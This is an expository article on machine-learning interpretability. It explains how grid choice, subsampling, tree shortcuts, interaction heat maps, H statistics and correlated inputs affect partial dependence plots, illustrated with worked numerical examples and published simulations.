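An equally spaced grid is easy to read but can put most of its points where there is little data. Suppose every house has between 50 and 200 square metres except one mansion of 1,000. A grid of 20 equally spaced values from 50 to 1,000 has only four points between 50 and 200 and 16 above. A quantile grid has about the same number of rows between neighbouring points, so nearly all its points fall between 50 and 200. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) repeats an earlier recommendation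 to prefer quantile grids. However, a quantile grid leaves a long straight line on the plot from the last ordinary house to the mansion, which readers may take for a finding.

Either grid can miss a narrow effect. Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026), in *WOODELF++*, describe a television-ratings model with a spike in viewers from 11:30 to 13:00. A grid with points at 6:00, 10:00, 14:00 and 18:00 misses it. In another of their examples, a fraud model predicts higher risk for users who leave their salary at the default of 60,000. They point out that even 1,000 grid values might miss an effect at a single number. A quantile grid is more likely to include the default if it is common. With 20 quantiles, a value that 10% of users share will always be on the grid.

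A tree-based model's prediction changes only when an input crosses one of the thresholds at which the trees split, so a grid of those thresholds captures every step in the curve. In a fraud-detection model, Wettenstein and colleagues needed only 66 such points to draw the exact curve for the transaction amount, while 100 equally spaced points still missed some of the jumps. They recommend these full plots for spotting overfitting and for checking that a curve never falls where it should only rise. Large models can have thousands of thresholds per input, so the speed of the calculation matters.

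### Cost and subsampling

A PD curve with K grid values takes K × n predictions, and a surface on a K by K grid takes K² × n. With 10,000 rows and a 20 by 20 grid, a surface takes four million predictions, compared with 400 for a slice. Ten inputs form 45 pairs, so a full set of heat maps takes 180 million predictions.

The simplest saving is to average over a random subset of the rows. Heiß and colleagues derive how much precision this costs. At any grid point, the variance of the estimate is

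variance of the ICE values at that point ÷ number of rows used.

For centred curves, the centred ICE values replace the raw ones. If the plotted input has no interactions, the centred values are the same for every row, so their variance is zero and a single row gives the correct shape. The average needs more rows when the centred values vary more from row to row.

The slopes 1, 1, 2 and 8 in the earlier example have a standard deviation of 2.9. In a large data set with the same proportions, a PD slope based on 100 random rows would typically be off by about 0.3, and one based on 400 rows by about 0.15. In the example of Goldstein and colleagues, the slopes of −5 and +5 have a standard deviation of 5, so 100 rows give a typical error of 0.5 in the slope for X₂, which is larger than the slope for X₁.

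Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, suggest checking whether a curve computed with 100 rows matches one computed with 200. They also tested subsampling on 96 data sets by comparing the sizes of the most important effects with those computed from all the rows. With 50 rows, at least one effect was off by more than 30% in 18 of the data sets. With 100 rows, this happened in nine, so 100 rows are often enough, but the check is still worth doing.

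### Faster calculation for trees

Friedman described a shortcut for tree-based models that needs no pass through the data. At a split on a plotted input, the calculation follows the branch that matches the grid value. At a split on a background input, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of the split's training rows that went down it. The result is the weighted average of the leaf values it reaches. In scikit-learn, this is the "recursion" method, the default for PD plots of the tree-based models that support it, and the general method is called "brute".

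Liu and colleagues show that the shortcut is only an approximation and can give different answers for two trees with identical predictions. The 100 houses from the earlier table are enough to demonstrate this. Suppose a tree predicts these prices:

| | 1 bedroom | 3 or 5 bedrooms |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m² | 100 | 130 |
| 100 or 200 m² | 200 | 260 |

In the data, 38% of the houses have one bedroom, so the exact PD at 50 square metres is 0.38 × 100 + 0.62 × 130 = 118.6. At 200 square metres it is 237.2.

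If the tree splits on bedrooms first, the shortcut uses the same weights and gets the same answers. If it splits on area first, the shortcut reaches the bedroom split with only the 30 smallest houses, 28 of which have one bedroom, and gets 102. At 200 square metres it gets 251.4, so the curve rises by 149.4 instead of 118.6, although the tree's predictions are the same. The shortcut has partly averaged over similar rows, to an extent that depends on the order of the splits, which the plot doesn't show.

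The shortcut was off by more than 30% in 33 of the 96 data sets, worse than using only 50 rows. In a model of who earns over $50,000 a year, the exact calculation gave a small positive interaction between age and being a husband at prime working age, and an effect near zero or slightly negative for wives. The shortcut gave zero for both husbands and wives.

The scikit-learn guide says its two methods will probably give different results when inputs are correlated. Scikit-learn supports ICE curves only with the brute method, so adding them to a plot can change the PD curve. An analyst who wants the average as defined should select "brute" explicitly.

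Newer algorithms are exact and fast. Each leaf of a tree applies to a box of input values, such as areas below 75 square metres and fewer than two bedrooms. For each leaf, Liu and colleagues' FastPD computes the share of all rows whose background values fit the box. These shares don't depend on the grid value, so one pass through the data is enough. To get the PD at a grid point, FastPD takes the leaves whose limits on the plotted inputs the point meets, multiplies each leaf's prediction by its share, and adds up the results.

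WOODELF++ by Wettenstein and colleagues is a faster exact method. They timed the calculations on a fraud data set with 472,432 rows and 397 inputs, using 100 boosted trees. Each time is for all inputs or all pairs of inputs, and those marked "est." are estimates.

| Exact calculation | scikit-learn | FastPD | WOODELF++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves, 5 grid values | 58.5 minutes | 99 seconds | 14.5 seconds |
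| Curves, 100 grid values | 19 hours (est.) | 99 seconds | 14.8 seconds |
| Surfaces, 5 by 5 grid | 35 days (est.) | 130 seconds | 19 seconds |

A finer grid adds almost no computing time to the two newer methods, so the full plots with every threshold are practical. The approximate shortcut took 3.3 seconds for the curves with five grid values, so for models like this one it now saves only about ten seconds.

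Both methods suit boosted trees, which are usually shallow. The computation they require grows exponentially with tree depth, so they can still be slow on a random forest of very deep trees. Neither method applies directly to a neural network, because it has no leaves to count. Liu and colleagues mention fitting a tree-based model to the network's predictions and analysing that instead, but the plot then also contains the errors of the substitute model. For such regressors, using the general method with a subsample of rows is more direct.

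## Reading a two-variable heat map for interaction

A heat map of two inputs combines each input's separate effect with their interaction. The separate effects alone can make the colour change along both axes, so a gradient from one corner to the opposite one is not evidence of an interaction.

The four corners of the map are enough to check. Suppose the prediction is 0 with both inputs low, 2 with only x₂ high, 3 with only x₁ high and 5 with both high. Raising x₂ adds 2 whether x₁ is low or high, so these corners show no interaction. If the last corner is 9 instead, raising x₂ adds 2 when x₁ is low and 6 when it is high. The interaction contrast is the difference between those two changes:

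contrast = f(high, high) − f(high, low) − f(low, high) + f(low, low).

It equals 5 − 3 − 2 + 0 = 0 in the first case and 9 − 3 − 2 + 0 = 4 in the second.

An interaction is easy to miss by eye when the separate effects are large. For the toy regressor f = 2 × area + 0.1 × area × bedrooms, the predictions for 50 square metres are 105 with one bedroom and 125 with five, and those for 200 square metres are 420 and 500. The interaction contrast is (500 − 420) − (125 − 105) = 60, but the colour scale covers a range of 395, most of which comes from area alone.

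A heat map shows no interaction if the change from left to right is the same in every row. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which the values fall by 10 and then by 20 down the rows, but moving across adds 20 in every row. Curved contour lines are not enough to show an interaction, since the function x₁² + x₂² has circular contours and no interaction.

Whether a heat map shows an interaction also depends on the scale of the prediction. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) uses the example of x₁ × x₂, whose interaction disappears when you take logarithms and get log x₁ + log x₂. Similarly, if a good location adds 20% to the price of any house, location and area interact in a model that predicts dollars but not in one that predicts log dollars. The colour legend should therefore state the scale.

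### Drawing the interaction by itself

To isolate the interaction over a whole PD surface, subtract both single PD curves from the joint PD:

I(x₁, x₂) = PD₁₂(x₁, x₂) − PD₁(x₁) − PD₂(x₂) + c,

where c is the constant that makes I average zero over the data. If the inputs are independent, c is the mean prediction. The table applies this to the corners 0, 2, 3 and 9, for a regressor with only two inputs and equal numbers of rows in each corner. The mean prediction is 3.5.

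| x₁ | x₂ | Joint PD | PD of x₁ | PD of x₂ | Interaction part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | +1 |
| Low | High | 2 | 1 | 5.5 | −1 |
| High | Low | 3 | 6 | 1.5 | −1 |
| High | High | 9 | 6 | 5.5 | +1 |

The interaction-only heat map displays the last column. It needs a diverging colour scale with a neutral colour at zero and limits equally far from zero, here −1 and +1. Otherwise a positive departure can look stronger than a negative one of the same size.

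The signs are easy to misread. The low-low corner is +1, but nothing special happens there, and the surface could equally be described as additive with 4 extra in the high-high corner. The calculation spreads that 4 over all four corners because it first attributes as much of the variation as it can to each input. The interaction-only map is therefore best read beside the joint one. *Function Trees* (Friedman, 2024) shows separate maps of the joint PD, its additive part and the interaction for a model of a robot arm.

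Someone who has only the plotted values can do a similar calculation without the model. Gao and Sun subtract each cell's row and column means from its value, then add back the overall mean. The two calculations agree when the inputs are independent but can differ otherwise. The means also need weights, and the choice of weights can move part of the surface between the separate effects and the interaction. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) describes both simple averages and averages weighted by how much data each cell contains, and repeats the subtraction until the table stops changing.

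A product of two inputs can consist mostly of their separate effects. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) points out that x₁ × x₂ is a pure interaction only if the two inputs are uncorrelated and average zero. If both are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the interaction left after removing the mean and each input's separate effect is (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½), which accounts for one-seventh of the product's variance.

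### The H statistic

Friedman and Popescu, in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, turn this share into a score. For inputs j and k,

H²ⱼₖ = Σᵢ [PDⱼₖ(xᵢⱼ, xᵢₖ) − PDⱼ(xᵢⱼ) − PDₖ(xᵢₖ)]² ÷ Σᵢ PDⱼₖ(xᵢⱼ, xᵢₖ)²,

where the sums run over the rows of the data and each PD has its own mean subtracted first. In the small table, the squares of the interaction part add up to 4. The joint PD minus its mean is −3.5, −1.5, −0.5 and 5.5, and those squares add up to 45. So H² is 4/45, or 0.09, and H is 0.30.

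A pair that hardly affects the prediction can have a much higher H². Suppose another pair has corner values of 0, 0, 0 and 0.01, a difference of ten dollars if f predicts prices in thousands. Its interaction part is only ±0.0025, but the denominator of H² is also tiny, so H² is one-third, nearly four times that of the first pair.

Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021), in *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*, therefore drop the denominator and use

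√[(1/n) Σᵢ (PDⱼₖ − PDⱼ − PDₖ)²],

which is in the units of the prediction. The two pairs now score 1 and 0.0025, or $1,000 and $2.50. The formula in *Feature Interaction*, a chapter of Molnar's online book on interpretable machine learning, omits the division by n, so its result grows with the number of rows.

Inglis and colleagues fitted a random forest to simulated data with ten inputs, five of them unrelated to the response. The original H indicated many strong interactions among those five, most of which disappeared in the unnormalised version, which omits the denominator. Gao and Sun compared the two versions for boosted trees on twelve functions with known interactions. The 15 highest-scoring pairs included 48% of the true interactions when ranked by H² and 88% when ranked without the denominator. The denominator also caused real interactions to rank lower when their inputs had strong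 separate effects.

H² is still useful for measuring how much of a particular heat map is interaction, but it is a poor guide to which heat maps deserve attention. To choose among them, Friedman and Popescu had already suggested dividing by the variance of all the model's predictions. Every pair of inputs then has the same denominator, so the ranking is the same as with the unnormalised statistic.

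Both versions still rely on PD's extrapolation. Take a regressor of area and bedrooms that predicts 2 × area + 10 × bedrooms for every combination among the 100 houses in the earlier table. For a five-bedroom house of 50 square metres, which doesn't exist in the data, it predicts 250 instead of 150. The joint PD at the real houses is unaffected, but the single curves average over that nonexistent house, so the curve for area is 22 higher at 50 square metres and the curve for bedrooms is 30 higher at five bedrooms. The unnormalised statistic is therefore 13, or $13,000, even though the regressor is exactly additive over every house in the data.

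Inglis and colleagues produced the same kind of error with a fitted random forest. When they gave two non-interacting inputs a correlation of about 0.92, the statistic indicated a moderate interaction between them, even when calculated without its denominator. Extrapolation can also push H² above 1, where it no longer makes sense as a share, according to the documentation for the R package *hstats*. Herbinger and colleagues note that even between 0 and 1, there is no agreed threshold for a strong interaction.

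### Interactions hidden by a third input

A heat map can look additive even when the two inputs interact. Suppose f = x₁ × x₂ × x₃, with independent inputs that all average zero. With x₃ at 1 the surface is x₁ × x₂, and with x₃ at −1 it is the same surface upside down. The inputs x₁ and x₂ interact at every value of x₃ except zero, yet both default plots are flat. The slice is flat because it fixes x₃ at 0, and the PD surface is flat because it equals x₁ × x₂ × (mean of x₃). Surfaces for positive and negative x₃ cancel in the PD average, just as the crossing ICE curves did.

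In a simulated example in Friedman's 2024 paper, one term of the true function is 15(x₄ + 0.4)(x₅ − 0.6)(x₆ + 0.2). The product x₄ × x₅ therefore has a coefficient of 3 when x₆ is 0, 33 when x₆ is 2 and −27 when x₆ is −2. On a common colour scale, the interaction map for x₄ and x₅ is almost blank both when averaged over x₆ and at x₆ = 0, but shows strong, opposite patterns at x₆ = 2 and x₆ = −2. In Friedman's model of hourly bicycle rentals, the interaction between temperature and time of day also differs between working and non-working days.

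Pairwise H statistics can't reveal a cancelled interaction, since they start from the same averaged surface. Two other statistics from *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* can. One measures whether input j interacts with anything at all:

H²ⱼ = Σᵢ [f(xᵢ) − PDⱼ(xᵢⱼ) − PD₋ⱼ(xᵢ,₋ⱼ)]² ÷ Σᵢ f(xᵢ)²,

where PD₋ⱼ is the joint PD of all the other inputs and f also has its mean subtracted. For x₁ × x₂ × x₃ it equals 1 for each input, while the pairwise surfaces are flat. A high overall score without any sizeable pairwise interaction is thus a reason to look for a third input.

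The other statistic tests a particular trio. Its numerator uses the part of the three-input PD that no combination of pairs explains:

PDⱼₖₗ − PDⱼₖ − PDⱼₗ − PDₖₗ + PDⱼ + PDₖ + PDₗ.

Once the analyst has found the third input, a panel of heat maps at several of its values shows what the average concealed.

### Choosing which pairs to plot

A model with 50 inputs has 1,225 pairs, so analysts usually plot only the most important inputs, but an input can have little effect on average and still interact with others. Friedman and Popescu first compute the interaction statistic H for each input, then the pairwise statistics for the inputs with high values, and then the three-way statistics. In their simulation, with 100 inputs of which eight mattered, the procedure correctly found one three-way interaction and one separate two-way interaction.

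Screening in this order saves a lot of time. Friedman estimated that searching 30 inputs for interactions of up to four at a time would take 36 days on a laptop. Discarding inputs with little overall interaction left six and cut the estimate to about half an hour. The suggested number of inputs to score in pairs in *hstats* is roughly the square root of the total. For 30 inputs, that is five or six, which gives at most 15 pairs instead of 435.

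The calculation for one pair still needs the joint PD at every row, and each of those values is an average of predictions over every row. This takes 250,000 predictions for a sample of 500 rows and 100 million for 10,000. Analysts therefore often use a sample, and *Feature Interaction* recommends repeating the calculation to check whether the scores are stable.

Stable interaction scores can still come from noise that the model has fitted. Friedman and Popescu check for this by refitting the model to artificial responses and comparing scores, much as the visual test for ICE curves compares plots. Gao and Sun propose a check that takes less computation and needs only two models, each trained on a separate part of the data. They keep a pair of variables if the second model reproduces enough of the first model's interaction pattern. In French motor insurance data, the second model reproduced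 78% of the pattern for the strongest pair, vehicle age and brand, but only 3% for the fifth-ranked pair, vehicle age and region.

The drawback is that each model trains on less data, a third of the rows in their experiments. Replication also doesn't remove errors that both models share. When Gao and Sun added noisy copies of two interacting inputs, their boosted trees kept two false pairs alongside the true one in 19 of 20 runs. A neural network kept only the true pair in 56 of 60 runs. *SAILS* (2026) detects interactions using accumulated local effects and remained reliable in a simulation with correlated inputs.

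Interaction scores are best used to choose which plots to examine, because the plots sometimes contradict them. Inglis and colleagues fitted a random forest to data on 777 American colleges to predict how many new students enrol. The numbers of applications, acceptances and full-time undergraduates all had high pairwise scores. But these inputs are highly correlated and their heat maps look linear, so the scores are probably spurious. In a second example, on cervical cancer, a pair of inputs with a moderate score had a flat surface.

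### The generalised pairs plot

The generalised partial dependence pairs plot of Inglis and colleagues shows the evidence for several pairs of inputs in one square grid, with a row and a column for each input.

- On the diagonal are the single PD curves, drawn over a sample of ICE curves.
- Above it are the two-variable PD surfaces, with areas outside the data hidden by default.
- Below it are scatterplots of the same pairs in the actual data, coloured by predicted value.

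The added scatterplots are valuable because a reader who finds an apparent interaction above the diagonal can check the matching plot below it to see whether the two inputs vary together, as they did in the college data.

The layout gets crowded quickly, since the seven inputs in the college example already need 21 surfaces and 21 scatterplots. The software can place important and strongly interacting inputs near the top left. For larger models, Inglis and colleagues offer a zigzag layout that keeps mainly the pairs above a chosen score, with neighbouring plots sharing an axis. The example in their guide to the R package *vivid* (Inglis, Parnell and Hurley, 2022) keeps the top 10% of pairs. The zigzag saves space but omits the scatterplots, leaving only small marks along the axes that show each input's own distribution but not whether two inputs are correlated.

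### Colour, smoothing and clipping

The colour limits can create or remove an apparent interaction. The corners in the earlier example were 0, 2, 3 and 9. If the scale stops at 5 and the software gives larger values the nearest available colour, the 9 has the same colour as a 5. The picture is then identical to that of the additive surface 0, 2, 3 and 5, so it shows no interaction.

By default, the *vivid* package sets the colour limits to the range of all the PD surfaces displayed, so it does not clip the surfaces. ICE curves and data points often go beyond that range, and the parts that do get the colour of the nearest limit. Two points with very different predictions can therefore both be dark red. The alternative setting covers every prediction but makes contrasts in the heat maps fainter. The plotmo package leaves blank holes, which look worse than clipped colours but let the reader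 see that something is missing.

When each map has its own colour limits, a surface with a $10 difference uses the full range of colours and looks as dramatic as one with a $9,000 difference. Common limits make sizes comparable, but one strong pair can make all the others look blank. The safest arrangement is to use common limits for comparing pairs and to add an enlarged version, with its own clearly labelled scale, for any pair that needs a closer look.

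Smoothing matters most for tree-based models, whose surfaces are stepped. If the software blends colours between grid points, a step looks like a gentle slope and a high value in a single cell spreads into its neighbours. The software interpolates these blended colours, so they are not model predictions. Drawing the unsmoothed cells first shows how much of the pattern comes from the model and how coarse the grid is.

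Using lines instead of a heat map avoids many of these choices. The analyst draws the PD curve for one input at several values of the other, and parallel curves mean the averaged surface has no interaction. *hstats* uses both displays for about 14,000 house sales in Miami, and both show that age affects the predicted log price less near the ocean. In the cervical cancer example, one pair of inputs had a fairly high interaction score, but the gap between its two curves did not vary with age.

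It is much less clear whether people read lines more accurately than heat maps. Britton (2019), in *VINE*, found that most evaluations of such visualisations were either examples constructed by their designers or purely qualitative user studies. Britton proposes measuring how well new predictions can be made from the information in a plot. This tests how faithfully the plot represents the model, but not whether a reader can tell an interaction from two separate effects.

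## How dependence between inputs distorts the surface

As the table of 100 houses showed, PD can combine a plotted value with background values that don't occur with it, such as five bedrooms in a house of 50 square metres. The regressor then predicts the price of a house unlike any in its training data. The plot includes that prediction but doesn't distinguish it from the others.

Some of these combinations are impossible. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy. Any method that varies one input and ignores the other will evaluate pregnant men as often as pregnant women. Other combinations are possible but missing from the data, such as a one-bedroom loft of 200 square metres. Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, considers missing combinations the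 more important problem, because a flexible model can predict poorly for them even when they make sense.

As shown earlier, dependence doesn't distort the shape of a PD curve if f is additive. It can distort the shape when a regressor follows an additive pattern where it has data but departs from it elsewhere. Training doesn't prevent this, because it only reduces errors on the training rows.

### How far a plot leaves the data at a correlation of 0.9

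Suppose x₁ and x₂ are standard normal inputs, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. A heat map from −2 to 2 on both axes seems reasonable, since about 95% of the values of each input are in that range. To see how far a point on the map is from the data, an analyst can compute its Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the centre in standard deviations after allowing for the correlation ρ. For these inputs it is the square root of

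D² = (x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) ÷ (1 − ρ²).

At the corner (2, 2), D² is (4 − 7.2 + 4) ÷ 0.19 = 4.21, so the distance is 2.05. At the corner (2, −2), D² is (4 + 7.2 + 4) ÷ 0.19 = 80, and the distance is 8.9. The two corners look equally remote on the map, and if the inputs were independent they would be, at 2.83 each. With the correlation, the data are less dense at (2, −2) than at (2, 2) by a factor of

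exp(−(80 − 4.21) ÷ 2) ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁷.

Even with a billion rows very close to (2, 2), there would almost certainly be none equally close to (2, −2).

The problem doesn't go away if x₂ is a background input and only x₁ is on the axis. Among rows with x₁ = 2, x₂ has a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of √0.19, or 0.44. A slice fixes x₂ at its median of 0, which is 4.1 of these standard deviations below the mean. Only about one in 55,000 rows with x₁ = 2 has an x₂ that low. PD does include suitable values of x₂, but gives them little weight:

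| x₁ | Mean of x₂ at this x₁ | Distance of the slice from that mean | PD weight within two standard deviations of that mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 standard deviations | 62% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.1 standard deviations | 45% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 4.1 standard deviations | 17% |

At every value of x₁, about 95% of real rows are within two conditional standard deviations of the conditional mean. Both procedures are therefore at their worst near the ends of the axis, where readers often look for thresholds and levelling off. The distortion is much smaller when the correlation is weaker. At a correlation of 0.5 and x₁ = 2, the slice is 1.2 conditional standard deviations from the conditional mean, and 76% of PD's weight is within two standard deviations of it.

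### Dependence within the plotted pair and with the background

If the two inputs on the axes of a heat map depend on each other, the unsupported predictions appear in the corners where there are no data. A scatterplot of the two inputs shows which corners these are. The unsupported predictions can't be seen in the single-input curves.

Kronseder's *PDP and Correlated Features* illustrates this with an invented function that predicts the size of a potato. The function adds up the soil and water the plant receives, but returns zero if there is far too much of one for the other, because the plant dies. All 100 observations come from farmers who keep soil and water in proportion, so none includes a dead plant. The two-variable PD shows the function exactly, including its regions of zeros. The single PD curves rise almost linearly up to about half the maximum amount and then bend, because they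 average in the zeros. A reader could easily conclude that extra water stops helping at that point, although potato size increases steadily with water in the farmers' data.

Dependence between a plotted input and the background is harder to notice. Suppose the heat map shows x₁ and a third input, x₃, that is independent of both x₁ and x₂. A scatterplot of x₁ against x₃ has no empty corners caused by dependence. But x₂ is now in the background, so at x₁ = 2 about 83% of the PD weight still goes to values of x₂ that hardly ever occur with that value of x₁. This affects the whole right-hand side of the map, including cells with plenty of data.

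Dependence can also change a curve without any bad extrapolation. Kronseder modelled daily bicycle rentals using the measured temperature, the "feels like" temperature, or both. The two temperatures are almost perfectly correlated. With only one in the model, the PD curve showed a clear effect. With both, each curve was flatter and neither showed the full effect of warm weather. This happened with a linear regression, a random forest and a support vector machine.

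The linear regression's curves describe f correctly, but they show how the prediction changes when the measured temperature rises and the feels-like temperature stays fixed, which is seldom what anyone wants to know. A heat map of both temperatures is more useful if the reader follows the diagonal, where the two rise together.

### What trees and neural networks predict outside the data

Each leaf of a regression tree predicts the average response of the training rows in its box of input values. The outermost boxes extend indefinitely, so a point far from the data gets the average of whichever rows the splits put in its box. Suppose the true response is x₁ + x₂² and every row has x₁ and x₂ nearly equal. At the point (0.2, 0.8), where there are no data, the true response is 0.84, but two trees that fit the training data equally well can predict different values. One that splits on x₂ puts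 the point in a leaf with rows near (0.8, 0.8) and predicts about 1.44, while one that splits on x₁ puts it with rows near (0.2, 0.2) and predicts about 0.24.

Hooker and Mentch fitted random forests, which average many such trees, to 200 rows in which the response was x₁ plus a little noise, x₂ had no effect, and the correlation between the inputs was 0.9. On a map with x₁ on the horizontal axis, the contours should be vertical lines. When the predictions of 100 forests were averaged, the contours were roughly vertical among the data but diagonal outside, so the predictions there depended on x₂. In the empty corners, each tree returned a local average from one end of the data or the other.

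Unlike a forest's predictions, a neural network's can keep rising or falling beyond the data, in directions that the data do not determine. For example, when the inputs are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, the functions x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ are similar on most of the data, because their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.45. Both equal 4 at (2, 2), but at (2, −2) the first is 0 and the second is 4. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on data like those used for the forests, the predictions varied much more from network to network away from the data than among them. This high variability was the networks' main fault, whereas the forests' was a consistent bias. Hooker and Mentch suspect that the networks behave like high-degree polynomials, which swing widely outside the range of the data.

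They also tested how these errors affect conclusions about which inputs matter. The response was a weighted sum of ten inputs plus noise, with a weight of 1 for each of the first five. They scored each input by shuffling its column and measuring how much the prediction error grew. Shuffling creates the same unrealistic combinations as PD. With independent inputs, forests, networks and linear models all ranked the inputs correctly. With a correlation of 0.9 between x₁ and x₂, forests and networks ranked these two above the other three inputs of equal weight, and often above one with a weight of 1.2. The networks' PD curves also varied more between repetitions. In a variation of the test, larger samples removed the overrating when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

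The linear models kept the correct ranking. Hooker and Mentch prove that the PD curve of a linear model is a straight line whose slope is the fitted coefficient, however strongly the inputs are correlated. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021) give the explanation in the title of the final version, *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the test with different software. Their forest again overrated the correlated pair, but their neural network scored the pair about the same as when the inputs were independent. The network's error on new data was as low as the noise allowed, so it had presumably learned something very close to the true linear function. Networks can evidently extrapolate well or badly, so a reviewer can't tell which to expect just from knowing that the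 model is a network.

### Two simulations with known effects

Apley tested PD curves in two simulations where the true effects are known. Both use 200 rows spread evenly along a segment of the line x₂ = x₁, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.05 added to each input. The rows form a diagonal strip that is narrow but wide enough to distinguish the effects of x₁ and x₂. The true response is x₁ + x₂², so a correct plot shows a straight line for x₁ and a parabola for x₂.

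In the first simulation, the response has no noise. Apley grew a large regression tree and pruned it to 100 leaves, about the best size according to cross-validation, which tests a model on rows held out of training. The PD curve for x₁ was much too high at low x₁ because the tree greatly overestimated the response in the empty corner where x₁ is low and x₂ is high, as in the calculation for the point (0.2, 0.8). The curve for x₂ was much too low at low x₂ because the tree underestimated the response in the opposite corner.

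M plots, which average only over similar rows, also did very badly. Their curves for the two inputs were nearly the same, and each mixed the effects of both. ALE, which adds up small changes in prediction among nearby rows, gave curves close to the true line and the true parabola.

The second simulation adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the response and replaces the tree with a neural network with one hidden layer of ten nodes. Apley chose the network's settings by repeated cross-validation, and the resulting r² was between 0.965 and 0.975, depending on the data set. The noise limits r² to about 0.972 in theory, so the network predicted about as well as any model could. Apley then generated 50 new data sets and refitted the network to each. The ALE curves were close to the true effects every time, but many of the PD curves were too inaccurate to be much use for understanding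 either effect.

Cross-validation did not reveal the problem because the held-out rows come from the same narrow strip as the training rows. A high r² shows that the network is accurate within the strip, but PD also averages the network's predictions in the two large empty areas on either side of it.

Both simulations favour ALE because the true response has no interaction and the inputs are very strongly dependent. They show that PD can fail badly even with an accurate model, but not that it usually does.

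### When the model has the right form

Apley allowed that a simple equation of the correct form might extrapolate reliably, and Grömping measured how much difference this makes. The true function was

200 + x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.1x₁x₂,

where x₁ has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and x₂ has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. Grömping generated 2,000 rows with noise for each of three correlations and fitted two linear models and two random forests. The table shows their mean squared errors against the true function over a whole rectangular grid, including corners without data.

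| Model | Correlation −0.9 | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with the interaction | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Linear, without the interaction | 29 | 28 | 30 |
| Forest, one randomly chosen input per split | 336 | 84 | 175 |
| Forest, choice of both inputs at each split | 133 | 32 | 78 |

The linear model with the right form was accurate almost everywhere, even with strongly correlated inputs. The forests were far less accurate, even though both explained between 95% and 98% of the variance in the training data at every correlation. Their training scores were almost identical, but one forest had more than twice the other's error on the grid.

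The worst forest also had a misleading PD curve for x₂, which was almost flat when it should have risen by 0.5 per unit. Each ICE curve rose slightly around the row's actual value of x₂ and fell elsewhere. At any given x₂, most of the curves were falling, so their average lost nearly all of the increase. ALE recovered roughly the right slope in the middle of the range but not at the ends.

With real data, nobody knows the correct equation, and a wrong one can extrapolate worse than a random forest. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted three models to the Boston housing data. A linear regression with all pairwise interactions predicted the test data best, with an r² of 0.92, compared with 0.85 for a neural network and 0.80 for a random forest, but it was by far the worst outside the data. Shuffling the input for land zoned for large plots increased the regression's mean squared error by about 220,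 whereas predicting the average home value for every row would give an error of 84. When Borgonovo and colleagues restricted the shuffling to realistic combinations of inputs, the increase fell to 0.72.

They also computed Shapley values, which rely on the same kind of averaging as PD. For one row with a home value of $8,800, the calculation included a prediction of about minus one million dollars. The forest was much less affected. Products of inputs can grow without limit outside the data, but a forest averages training responses, so its predictions stay within their range. This prevents absurd prices, but the shape of a curve can still be wrong, as it was for Grömping's forests.

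Strong correlation between inputs doesn't always visibly distort the curves. Grömping modelled the fuel economy of 392 cars, in which horsepower and engine displacement have a correlation of 0.90. A random forest's PD and ALE curves were fairly similar for all four inputs plotted. A linear model with a few interactions fitted the data about equally well, but its PD and ALE curves for horsepower clearly differed. Grömping suggests this is probably because the forest's ICE curves are flat for extreme combinations of inputs, while the linear model's interactions contribute a lot there.

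Kronseder also found that the distortion depends on the shape of the true function. In simulations with 500 rows and a correlation of 0.9, a forest's PD curves were not much worse than with independent inputs when the response was a simple sum. When the effect of x₁ was a sine wave, the curves for both x₁ and x₂ were distorted, even though the effect of x₂ was still linear. A reviewer can therefore use a correlation coefficient to decide whether to look more closely, but not to determine how wrong a particular curve is.

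### The defence of partial dependence

Grömping nevertheless argues that PD is the only one of these averages that makes sense in principle. In the function above, raising x₂ by one unit changes the response by −0.5 + 0.1x₁. PD uses the overall mean of x₁, which is 10, and gives a slope of 0.5 whatever the correlation. ALE uses the mean of x₁ among rows with similar x₂. At x₂ = 40, its slope is 0.14 if the correlation is 0.9 and 0.86 if the correlation is −0.9. For the same function, the ALE curve bends upwards in the first case and levels off in the second. Grömping objects that ALE moves part of the interaction into the curve for a single input, much as M plots mix in the effects of correlated inputs, and calls ALE plots "defective" for this reason.

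Apley had discussed a similar case, f = x₁ × x₂ with positively correlated inputs that average zero. The PD curve for x₁ is flat and the ALE curve is a parabola. Apley suggests that the parabola may be more informative, because rows with a positive x₁ tend to have a positive x₂, so raising x₁ usually raises their predictions, while for rows with a negative x₁ it usually lowers them. Grömping replies that the same reasoning could also be used to defend M plots. Apley also calls the debate "largely academic", since no single curve adequately describes the effect of x₁ when the interaction is strong.

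Both sides have a point, because the two curves average the same slopes over different groups of rows. But Grömping's argument applies fully only to a regressor that is accurate everywhere, and Grömping concedes that PD has a severe extrapolation problem with flexible models and correlated inputs. People need plots most for those models. Grömping recommends drawing PD with ICE curves and marking each row's actual prediction on its curve, so that readers can see how much of the picture lies away from the data.

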